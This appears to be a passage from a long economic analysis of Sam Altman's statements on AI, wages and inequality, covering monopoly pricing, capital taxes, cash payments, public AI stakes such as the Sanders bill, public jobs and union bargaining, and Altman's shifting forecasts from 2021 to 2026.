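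Citrini's crash is therefore unlikely, but its account of who gains is more plausible. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person rose while wages stagnated, without a collapse in spending. Cowen was confident that prices would have to fall far enough for most people to afford plenty of the new goods, since AI companies need customers. That would be little comfort to the product manager. Even if AI made half of everything she used to buy free, the other half would still cost up to $90,000 a year, and she earns $45,000. The free half might well include legal letters and software, but it would not include her rent.

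### "Too cheap to meter" and "on a meter"

Altman said that intelligence should become "too cheap to meter". Within two minutes, he compared it to water and electricity and predicted that people would buy it from OpenAI "on a meter".

The first phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who predicted in 1954 that Americans' children would have electricity too cheap to meter. The nuclear industry later said he had meant fusion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers and concludes that he meant fission. Power companies disliked the phrase from the start. One executive called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill, and a trade magazine said utilities would welcome many more customers "with a meter in each and every one."

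Strauss didn't promise free electricity. A few days after the speech, he compared it to water, which he said was already too cheap to meter. He was a New Yorker, and the Atlantic Council points out that New York's water utility covered its costs with a flat charge. A flat charge makes sense when supplying one more gallon costs almost nothing.

This also reconciles Altman's two statements if they describe different customers, though he didn't say they do. An ordinary chatbot question costs so little that a flat subscription can cover it, as it does a phone call. But Altman also expected customers to spend tens of millions of dollars, and someday billions, on a single valuable problem, and no company would sell that for a flat fee. While chips are short, even small requests take capacity from other users at busy times. Gizmodo took the second statement to mean that Altman himself would collect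 the bills.

### Who keeps the gains

Cheap production doesn't guarantee cheap prices. Suppose each of the town's 200 letters costs an AI company $4 to produce, including a normal return for its investors. (The last row of the table assumes that sales rise by about 0.65% whenever the price falls by 1%, which fits the original example.)

| | Price | Letters sold | AI company's extra profit | Saving on the ten letters people bought before |
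|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $4 | 200 | None | $3,960 |
| Monopoly | $390 | About 10 | About $3,860 | $100 |
| Regulated price | $5 | About 173 | About $173 | $3,950 |

If several AI companies compete, the price falls to $4 and customers keep the gains. A monopolist only has to undercut the lawyers. Because people spend less on letters in total when the price falls, it would earn less by cutting the price any further, so it charges $390. Most of what the lawyers used to earn becomes its profit.

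Nominal GDP fell in the example because people spent less on letters as they got cheaper. That drop in spending is also why a monopolist would never make them cheap. Altman's world of falling prices therefore depends on competition among companies like his. Without enough competition, GDP may hold up while income moves from labor to capital.

Regulators set prices for many electricity and water companies to cover their costs and a fair return. Altman compared AI to those utilities but didn't mention price regulation. In the table, the regulator has guessed the cost slightly too high, which does little harm. But AI's costs change much faster than a water company's. If the company's costs fell 80% in 22 months, as prices in the OECD index did, and the regulator had not caught up, a letter would still sell for $5 but cost 80 cents to make.

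The lawyers lose their old business in every row, and either their customers or the AI company's owners end up with the money, depending on the row.

There are several reasons to expect competition in AI. *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* argues that customers could use an AI agent to find a cheaper one, so OpenAI could not take a commission on their purchases for long. It also argues that a company that replaced $100 of labor with $70 of AI would soon pay $7, and then 70 cents. Altman told the summit that the basic science would become common knowledge and "fit on a T-shirt", and that China already led in open-source models and in running slightly older models cheaply. He thought the biggest differences between companies might come from how much infrastructure each had.

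If he is right, the owners of scarce computing power could keep much of the gain even while AI companies compete fiercely. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that at market rents for GPUs, an AI data center pays back its cost in about a year. A machine that cost $100 would earn about $100 in its first year, nearly three times the roughly $35 needed to make it worth buying. Profits like that normally attract more building until rents fall, but the memory chips and electricity that builders need are also scarce.

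Altman warned about this shortage too. If there isn't enough AI, he said, either OpenAI can't sell it, or the price gets very high and "it kind of goes to rich people", or society makes central planning decisions about who gets it, which he thought almost always go badly. His answer was to "flood the market". That answer suited both a company raising money for data centers and the infrastructure investors in the room, but more supply would lower the price. His argument is also an ordinary lesson about scarcity, although he had just been struck by a quotation to the effect that such lessons would hardly help.

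A low price would not give everyone equal access, because people who can spend billions on one problem will still get far more than people who can spend $20 a month. This gap may not matter much for a medical question, where a good answer is useful whatever anyone else has, but it matters a great deal in a lawsuit or a wage negotiation, where a worker with a cheap AI may face an employer who can afford to run a thousand.

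## Whether it is true that nobody knows what to do

When Altman said "I don't think anyone knows what to do", he could have meant that nobody has any ideas, that people have ideas but can't agree on them, or that nobody knows which ideas would work. The first was never true. In 2021, Altman had published a plan to tax companies and land, and 26 days after the summit, on April 6, OpenAI released a policy paper with 20 more proposals.

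Judging by the one-line summaries in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, eleven of the proposals concern the economy and nine concern safety and oversight. OpenAI presented them as a starting point for debate. Its web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 for work that builds on them. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June 9.

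Matt Bruenig, who writes about welfare policy, thinks the problem is easier than Altman suggests. *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), an essay he published the same month as the summit, argues that solutions to inequality and insecurity "have already been figured out" and that productive technology makes them easier to carry out. His editor pointed out that most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, retired or caring for someone. The country already supports them with pensions, schools and health care.

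That is a good answer to how people without wages could eat. But workers who lose out to machines may also lose useful work and any say over their working lives. A remedy for one of these losses may do little for the others.

### Replacing lost income

American workers and their employers together pay a 15.3% tax on most wages, which funds Social Security and part of Medicare. If income moves from wages to profits, this tax raises less money. GDP is about $33 trillion, so if labor's share of it fell by one percentage point, workers would lose roughly $330 billion a year and these programs would lose up to $50 billion. OpenAI's paper therefore suggests shifting taxes toward capital, for example by raising taxes on corporate profits and capital gains. It also mentions a possible tax on automated labor.

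Payroll taxes also make people more expensive relative to machines. In the earlier bargaining example, a firm with a $30 machine would pay a worker up to $30 an hour. With the employer's half of the payroll tax, it would pay her at most about $27.90.

A tax on AI would have the opposite effect. If a 10% tax raised the cost of the machine to $33, the worker's wage would rise from $25 to $26.50. Representative Greg Casar of Texas and other House Democrats have proposed an excise tax on major AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). The rate would rise automatically with unemployment, and the money would fund jobs in construction, child care and elder care. But such a tax would also fall on AI that helps people do their jobs, and a company could avoid some of it by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

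The main objection to taxing capital is that people may invest less. In Korinek and Suh's model, investment keeps workers scarce as automation spreads, so a heavy tax on all investment could lower wages. A tax on unusually high profits would do less harm, because investors would still earn enough to keep building. But it is hard to tell how much of a profit is unusual when the equipment behind it loses a third of its value every year.

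Governments could give the money to people as cash. Altman helped fund one of the largest American trials of this idea, run by the nonprofit OpenResearch. Starting in late 2020, the trial gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A lottery assigned another 2,000 people to a comparison group, which received $50 a month.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients' incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,500 a year lower than those of the comparison group. Recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The extra time went mostly to leisure, and recipients did not end up in better jobs.

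Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group and earned $1,500 less, so they kept most of the gain. The payments did less for health. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients at first felt less stress and had less trouble affording food, but these improvements faded.

The trial provides little evidence about a world with too few jobs. Its recipients lived among people who were still working, and they knew the payments would stop. Evidence about permanent payments comes from Alaska, which has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though it increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, too little for anyone to live on.

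Paying $1,000 a month to all 340 million Americans would cost $4.08 trillion a year. Corporate earnings reached a record annual rate of $4.42 trillion in the third quarter. Even a 90% tax on the earnings of all companies, including AI companies, would not cover the cost.

Paying people only when they need it would be much cheaper. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress, proposed an "AI dividend" that would start if AI displaced many workers. He compared it to fire insurance in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). OpenAI's paper similarly suggests expanding cash, training and other support once disruption passes a set threshold.

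The threshold is hard to choose. Economists still disagree about whether AI has displaced workers on a large scale, so a law that depended on the answer would invite constant disputes. The House bill avoids this by using the unemployment rate, whatever the cause. But the unemployment rate would have missed most of the damage researchers have reported so far, which is lower pay and less hiring of young people.

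Wage insurance, which OpenAI also lists, deals with lower pay directly. The United States tried it for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. If such a worker went from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one, the government paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, compares workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the program paid for itself. Congress still let the wider trade program that included it lapse in 2022.

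None of these payments necessarily gives workers more bargaining power. If a worker receives $1,000 a month whether or not she takes a job, the payment doesn't change how much she gains by taking one. It helps her bargain only by letting her wait longer for a better offer, and the OpenResearch recipients did not get better jobs. Unemployment benefits do strengthen her bargaining position, because she loses them when she accepts work. But they also make it more likely that no wage will suit both her and an employer who could use a cheap machine instead.

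### Owning part of the machines

If machines earn most of the income, people could live on it by owning the machines. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* makes this argument for OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund, which would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. In its paper, OpenAI admits that the gains might otherwise concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI".

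OpenAI was also in talks to donate shares to the US government. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, relayed a CNBC report that Altman and the White House had been discussing the idea for more than a year, which would mean the talks began well before the summit. In early July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described them as still at an early stage. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the stake at 1% to 5% and said taxpayers would pay nothing. Altman suggested that other AI companies also donate shares.

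Senator Bernie Sanders wanted ten times as much. On June 18 he introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. It would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI, so that the public would receive half of the AI business only. Sanders's office promised everyone a first annual payment of more than $1,000 in its press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

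The table shows what these stakes would be worth to each of 340 million Americans if a fund paid out 4% of its value a year, about as much as a well-diversified fund can spend without shrinking over time.

| Fund | Total value | Value per person | Payment per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $6 |
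| Sanders's fund, by his estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $824 |
| Fund that could pay $1,000 a month | $102 trillion | $300,000 | $12,000 |

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring. The $1 trillion figure comes from Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced trillion-dollar share offerings. The higher valuation adds less than a dollar to the yearly payment. If the government instead put OpenAI's 5% into investment accounts for children, each of the roughly 73 million Americans under 18 would have about $580 at the lower valuation.

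OpenAI's offer would therefore replace almost none of a person's wages. It could matter if the company became many times larger or other companies followed, but even a tenfold rise in OpenAI's value would bring the payment to only $50 a year. The amount in the last row looks impossible for the United States. Norway's fund already holds about that much per citizen, but Norway has fewer than 6 million people and built its fund over three decades.

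Sanders's figure of more than $1,000 comes from a payout of 5% instead of 4%, and the companies may not have the money to fund it. His bill forbids the fund to sell its shares, and he told reporters that the payments would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, each American would receive about $206 a year. The fund could use its votes to demand larger dividends, but that would leave the companies less to invest.

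His press release also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is true only in that the public would have paid nothing for its shares. If the companies' value halved, the fund's value would halve too, and everyone's payment would eventually shrink.

Sanders wants the public to have a say in company decisions as well as a share of the money. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions that threatened jobs. A 5% stake would give the public no such veto. When Altman met him in June, Sanders dismissed a voluntary offer of "5 per cent of our profits" as buying off the public, according to The Next Web (2026). While OpenAI is losing money, 5% of its profits would be worth less than 5% of its shares.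 In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said Altman "was not enthusiastic" about his bill.

President Trump likes the idea of a public stake too. He told reporters in June that AI companies could give "pieces" to the public, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner." *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported later that month that he was exploring state investments in AI firms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked officials to study "universal basic capital", which would give people assets instead of cash, according to Gizmodo. A survey reported in July found that 69% of respondents supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

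This broad interest has produced little so far. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reported that the White House had released no details as of July, and warned that companies or shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. By early December, neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced a transfer of shares, and the Sanders bill had not become law. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January.

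Even an established fund depends on politics. Alaska's dividend used to follow a formula, but since 2016 the state's politicians have usually paid less than it would give, because they needed the money for other things. A national dividend would face the same pressure, and the people who depended on it would need enough political power to defend it.

### When the government profits from AI companies

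A government that owns shares in AI companies also has to regulate them. Suppose a safety rule would lower the companies' value by 10%. If the public owned 5% of OpenAI, it would lose about $4.3 billion, or $13 a person. With the Sanders fund, it would lose $700 billion, or about $2,060 a person. A stake large enough to replace a meaningful amount of income would therefore give the government a strong reason to regulate weakly. Avoiding that would require a stake so small that it paid people almost nothing.

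The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, raises the related worry in *AI* that a government with seats on the boards of rival companies would care about the profits of the whole industry, and so might prefer that the rivals not compete hard. In the example of the town that buys legal letters, competition saved the townspeople $3,960, while a monopoly saved them only $100. If the public owned half of the monopoly, it would also receive $1,930 of the profit, but its total gain of $2,030 would still be only about half the gain under competition.

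Another concern is that a government stake could serve as a rescue. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argued that Altman's offer was meant to signal to investors that the government was on his side. He thought OpenAI was in financial trouble and would benefit from having the government as its "chief salesperson". He cited Intel as a precedent. After the government took 10% of the chipmaker in 2025, the commerce secretary urged other technology companies to buy its chips, and its share price rose by almost 400%. Intel also cut about 15% of its workforce, so public ownership did not protect jobs there.

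Sanders's bill would ban the fund from bailing out AI companies. That might not prevent a bailout in a crisis, because a later Congress could use other money. Voters would also have more reason to want a bailout if their yearly payments depended on it.

Some of these problems have solutions. A fund with small stakes in thousands of companies, like Norway's, gains little from protecting any one of them, and OpenAI's paper proposes a diversified fund. But somebody would have to pay for the rest of the portfolio, since OpenAI can donate only its own shares. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. (This is Elizabeth Wilkins, not the Futurism writer.) Public ownership could give citizens a say they would not get from a tax, but only if they can vote out whoever controls the shares.

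Government stakes are also becoming common in other industries. The podcast counted 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, in businesses from rare earths to nuclear energy. PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI’s Potential Wealth Boom* notes that the government has also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it special rights over decisions. The government already knows how to acquire shares, but it has no settled rules for who should vote them or receive the money.

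### Keeping people in work

Gene Sperling, who ran economic policy in the White House under presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks dividends are the wrong goal. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, published on November 20, argues that the government should aim for full employment, meaning that everyone who wants a job can get one. He agrees that the country would need to tax and share large AI gains. But he objects that supporters of equal payments to everyone undervalue the purpose and social contact people get from work and overlook how full employment strengthens workers. He also argues that the payments would use up money that could create jobs, and that the country would miss the chance to put more people into useful work such as care.

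Some figures illustrate his point about money. If a public job costs $60,000 a year, including supervision and equipment, $600 billion would pay for 10 million jobs. The same sum would give every American $1,765, which is far too little for someone who has lost a salary and more than many others need.

Public jobs would also raise wages elsewhere. If the government offered the worker in the bargaining example $25 an hour, $5 more than her outside option, a firm with a $30 machine would have to pay her $27.50 instead of $25. If the machine's cost fell to $22, the firm would use the machine, but she would still have the public job. Unlike a union, a public employer can help her even after a machine costs less than she does.

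Sperling's historical model is the New Deal. Unemployment was 24.9% in 1933, and Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending checks would cost much less than housing, feeding and supervising people in work programs. Roosevelt chose jobs anyway because he thought people needed self-respect as well as money. Sperling cites research finding that men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men to plant trees and build parks, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives.

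Those men later went into an economy that needed their labor. If machines could do nearly everything, public jobs would have to last indefinitely, and people may not get much self-respect from a job that everybody knows a machine could do better. Care work is more promising because many people want a human carer, but a laid-off programmer may be neither good at it nor happy doing it. If the public jobs paid too little, they would be a poor substitute for the ones people lost, but if they paid well, they would draw nurses and builders away from other employers.

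Sperling's case does not depend on machines doing everything. He writes that unemployment is a very low 4.1%, and in his longer essay, *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he distinguishes the possibility of serious disruption for millions of workers from that of a world in which people hardly work. Public jobs are a reasonable remedy for disruption, and the government could expand or shrink the program as needed.

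Shorter hours are another way to keep people employed. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, points out that even an enormous rise in productivity need not destroy jobs, since people can work fewer hours a week or fewer weeks a year. OpenAI's paper supports a 32-hour week, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. If AI lets a company with 100 employees produce the same output in 20% less time, it can keep all of them and cut their week from 40 hours to 32. It can also pay them the same weekly wage, because its sales have not changed.

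But the company could instead lay off 20 people and save a fifth of its payroll. A 32-hour week with full pay uses up that saving, and the company still has to pay for the AI. Few employers will choose the shorter week unless a law, a union or a shortage of workers makes them, so shorter hours depend on workers already having some bargaining power.

### Giving workers more bargaining power

OpenAI's paper proposes giving workers formal input into how employers use AI. It also proposes "efficiency dividends", which would turn productivity gains into higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. Tech Policy Press objects that the paper assumes strong worker rights even though AI undermines workers' position. The one-line summaries don't explain why an employer would share a gain it could keep. An employee who sits on a committee but can't stop or delay a decision has little power over it.

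Portable benefits, another of OpenAI's ideas, would help a worker in almost any bargain, though they wouldn't stop a machine from replacing her. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer and risk losing it if they leave. If avoiding that risk is worth $2 an hour to a worker, her $20 outside option is worth only $18, and her wage in the example falls from $25 to $24. Benefits that follow her from job to job would give her that dollar back.

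Sectoral bargaining is a more ambitious remedy, in which a single agreement sets minimum pay and working conditions for a whole industry, as in many European countries. American unions usually negotiate with one employer at a time, so a company that grants a large raise may lose business to rivals that pay less. Sectoral bargaining in the United States would generally require the employers' consent or a new law.

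California came close in 2023, when it created a council of workers, employers and members of the public to set standards for fast-food chains. The same law raised the chains' minimum wage to $20 an hour in April 2024. Reich and Sosinskiy, at the University of California, Berkeley, found no job losses from the increase, while Clemens, Edwards and Meer estimated that it eliminated about 18,000 jobs. A higher minimum wage gives restaurants another reason to buy ordering screens.

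The main weakness of sectoral bargaining over pay is that a $30 machine costs every company in the industry $30, so even a union that represents the whole industry can't win more than that without losing jobs.

Unions can win more by negotiating over how the firm uses machines. If a contract forbids the firm from replacing the worker with a machine, the firm can no longer threaten to do it, and her wage in the example returns to $60. But the contract also has to cover the firm's rivals. If they used machines and cut the value of her hourly output from $100 to $50, an even split would leave her with $35. An industry-wide agreement on how companies may use AI therefore protects workers better than an industry-wide wage or a contract with a single firm.

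Hollywood screenwriters, for example, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract with the major studios that prevents companies from requiring them to use AI, or from using AI-written text to reduce their credit and pay. The contract did not ban AI or guarantee anyone a job, and writers still suffered when the studios ordered fewer shows. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a stronger contract in 2025 that rules out fully automated terminals.

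Customers pay for such protection through higher prices, and people outside the union may lose opportunities. The contracts also do not bind everyone. A teenager who makes films with AI at home has no contract with the screenwriters, and shippers can send some of their cargo through other ports.

Both unions won these terms because employers could not do without their members. A screenwriters' strike would be a much weaker threat if studios could produce good scripts without writers. Workers who want a say over AI therefore have good reason to negotiate before it can do their jobs, while a strike would still hurt the employer.

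### What nobody knows

Economists best understand the remedies for the kind of damage they have seen before. When people lose good jobs and find worse ones, wage insurance helps. When many people are out of work for a few years, governments can pay benefits or create jobs. If Altman meant that nobody knows how to help these people, he was wrong, though he may reasonably doubt that Congress will act.

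Disagreement in Congress is narrower than his remark suggests. Sanders, Trump and Altman all favor some form of public stake in AI companies but disagree about how large it should be, whether companies should have a choice, and who should control the votes. Sperling rejects equal payments as the main answer but supports taxing large AI gains to pay for something else. These are ordinary political disputes over money and power, and an election or a recession could settle them without anyone learning anything new.

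The remark is most accurate for a future in which most people can no longer earn a living from their work. All the evidence about remedies comes from economies that still needed workers. Even in Alaska, which makes permanent payments to residents, most adults have jobs and use their wages to cover the rest of what they need. A trial in one town could not show whether such payments would work in that future, because residents could still find work elsewhere and taxpayers outside the town would fund the payments. Nobody has seen how a whole country would finance them for decades, or whether people without economic leverage could stop a later government from cutting them.

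Governments can act before they answer those questions. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a paper from November 2026, calls uncertainty about the pace of job losses "no excuse" for failing to help workers now. Reviving wage insurance would be useful even if AI's effects turned out to be modest, and a tax or benefit that grows with unemployment would cost little if unemployment stayed low.

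## Altman's own plans and forecasts, from 2021 to 2026

Almost exactly five years before the summit, Altman published *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021), a detailed plan for sharing the wealth that AI creates. He predicted that as software took over more work, "even more power will shift from labor to capital," and that most people would end up worse off unless public policy changed. The title refers to the decades-long pattern in which chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, food and education getting cheaper at that rate. American consumer prices have risen by about a quarter since then.

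### The 2021 plan

Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, funded by two yearly taxes. Companies above a certain valuation would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value, in cash. Each year the fund would distribute dollars and shares to every citizen over 18. He preferred a tax in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them abroad, and because people who own shares want the companies to do well.

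The saved copy of the essay shows how Altman projected the payments ten years ahead:

| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling in a decade | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall caused by the taxes | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
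| For each of 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

He put the result at about $13,500 a year. Nearly two-thirds would arrive as shares, which people would have to sell to get cash. The projection is also generous, because it applies the tax to the value of all American companies, although the plan would exempt smaller ones.

The full rate would take effect only after GDP had grown 50% from the time the law passed. Altman noted that the last such increase had taken 13 years, but he expected AI to make growth "extremely rapid". If GDP instead went "down and down" while life improved, as he described at the summit, the tax would never reach its full rate, however rich the owners of AI became.

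In the long run, Altman's plan was as ambitious as Senator Sanders's bill. A company that issued 2.5% more shares every year would have given away half of its stock after 28 years. Sanders's bill would take half at once, but only from the largest AI companies, while Altman's tax would have covered large companies of every kind.

Altman also worried that people would vote themselves ever larger payments, so he suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the range within which Congress could set the tax. The range's lower limit would also offer some protection against cuts like those Alaskans have seen in their dividend. But three-quarters of the states would have to ratify the amendment.

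The plan did little for workers' bargaining power, because people would get the payment whether or not they took a job. Altman expected people to keep working, often in jobs with little economic value "in the way we think of value today". He accepted that labor would lose power to capital and proposed making everyone a small owner of capital.

He called the fund a conversation starter, and the following year he discussed it with the tax economist William Gale in a GovAI webinar, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. Still, he ended the essay confidently, writing that "a great future isn't complicated" and that it needed technology to create wealth and policy to distribute it fairly.

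### Capitalism, compute and cash

That confidence faded over the next five years, but his diagnosis hardly changed. In February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he told Forbes he could "imagine all these ways" that AGI "breaks capitalism" (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT*). He also said he loved capitalism but hoped people would "find a way better one". He didn't explain how AGI would break capitalism, and went on to discuss OpenAI's unusual corporate structure rather than workers.

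Altman's remark about labor and capital at the summit was close to something he had written 13 months earlier. In *Three Observations*, an essay posted on his blog on February 9, 2025, he wrote that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up" and that this "may require early intervention." He added that spreading the benefits of AI more equally might require new ideas. Also in early 2025, he first raised the idea of giving the US government a stake in OpenAI, according to Gooya News' Persian-language report *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026).

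The essay mentions one "strange-sounding" remedy, a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. On the All-In podcast in 2024, Altman had imagined people using their share of compute, reselling it, or donating it to research. The idea is appealing if wages come to depend on the price of compute, as they do in Restrepo's model, because everyone would own some of the compute that replaces their work.

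But a fixed budget would be poor insurance against losing a job, because its cash value would fall just as cheaper machines took people's jobs. Suppose it covers ten hours of office work a week. When a machine costs $30 an hour, a person could sell her budget for $300 a week. If the cost falls to $15, the worker in the earlier bargaining example loses her job to the machine, and her budget is worth only $150 a week. To protect her, the budget would have to grow as compute got cheaper, or she would have to be good at using it herself.

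As an alternative, *Three Observations* suggests driving the cost of intelligence "as low as possible". That would help people as customers, but many could lose as workers, so the suggestion could easily further upset the balance it is meant to protect. In the same example, cutting the cost of the machine from $30 to $22 lowers the worker's wage from $25 to $21.

In September 2025 he gave a third answer in a blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*. He wrote that access to AI might one day be a human right, and that if compute was too scarce to serve everyone, society would have to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every child. "No one wants to make that choice, so let's go build," he wrote. He made the same case to BlackRock's investors six months later.

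Altman had also become less enthusiastic about plain cash. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him telling the comedian Theo Von in 2025 that he "used to be really excited" about universal basic income but would now want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". He already preferred ownership in 2021, when the OpenResearch trial had barely begun, so that preference did not originate with the trial's mixed results, which came out in 2024. By 2025, however, he no longer gave a tax rate or the size of a payment.

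In the same interview, Altman said, "No one knows what happens next," which is very like the summit's most famous line. Lichtenberg (2025) put the quote in the headline of *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*.

### "Delighted to be wrong"

On May 26, 2026, eleven weeks after the summit, Altman spoke at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) quotes him saying OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he said. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now", and he did not expect the "jobs apocalypse" some other AI companies talked about.

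The description of his record is fair. In 2021 he predicted that software would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and it did so sooner. The extremely rapid growth he expected has not happened.

Altman attributed the missing job losses to the "human part" of many jobs. He had let an AI that introduced itself as "Sam's AI" answer his Slack messages and emails, and he learned from the result that "we really do care about people". He went back to answering some messages himself.

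The anecdote is weak evidence for other people's jobs, because somebody who writes to the chief executive of OpenAI wants an answer from him in particular. A bank customer who asks about a lost card mostly wants a new one. Altman had already written in another blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025 that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. He also expected "whole classes of jobs going away" in that post.

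OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), published a month before the Sydney talk, covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs. It argues that AI can do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, because customers may want a person, an institution may need somebody to hold accountable, or lower prices may bring in enough extra business to keep everyone employed.

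In August, on David Senra's podcast, Altman gave a different reason. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language digest of the interview, he had thought in 2023 that AI would quickly reshape the software industry, but he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. He himself still clicked through emails, copied and pasted, and kept a to-do list as he had for twenty years, even though he had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

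These explanations lead to opposite forecasts. If customers insist on people, many jobs are safe for as long as that preference lasts, but if companies are just slow, the losses are only delayed. Altman has not said how much weight he gives to each explanation, but in Sydney he allowed for the second. He said that he had called job losses a real risk and that "it still may" happen. Axios left out that qualification when it reported that he had been wrong to expect AI to wipe out entire categories of jobs.

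### Busier people and small businesses

In July, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* that people "never get the promise of the four-hour work week at mass scale" and that he did not expect AI to change that. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI*, took this as a sign that technology executives had stopped promising leisure. Altman's remark looks like a reversal, since OpenAI's April paper had suggested trials of a 32-hour week.

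But somebody can consistently support a 32-hour week and think a four-hour one is a fantasy. Altman also said people would be busier "than we thought we were supposed to be", which compares the future with old predictions, not with the present. The tone is still hard to reconcile with the April paper. He predicted that people would complain about being busy but "secretly we're going to be happy". That may be true of people who run companies, but Galbraith's steelworkers were busy for 72 hours a week because they had so little power.

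In August, Altman told Senra that AI companies had spent years talking about extinction and lost jobs and had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). He parodied their usual message as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts." He wanted companies to promise people "more power and personal freedom" instead, and predicted the greatest boom in small businesses ever seen.

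That prediction bears on bargaining power more directly than anything he said in May. If a worker can use cheap AI to earn $28 an hour on her own instead of $20, a firm with a $30 machine has to pay her $29 instead of $25. Self-employment would then raise her pay, as a union or a public job might. But her neighbors can buy the same AI and start the same business, and her customers can use it instead of hiring her. She would keep the $28 only if she had something else to sell, such as a reputation, a license or a skill that AI lacks.

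### October to December

In late October, Moore (2026) reported in *I think this is a great time to go do the new thing* that Altman advised young people entering work to try something different in order to stand out against AI. This is reasonable advice for one person, but it can't help everyone in a generation stand out.

The same month, OpenAI published an essay in *The future of the firm* by two young employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, who were writing for themselves, not the company. Their big questions include whether workers will have more or less agency and whether pay gaps will widen. People inside OpenAI, then, still regarded the question Altman had raised in March as open.

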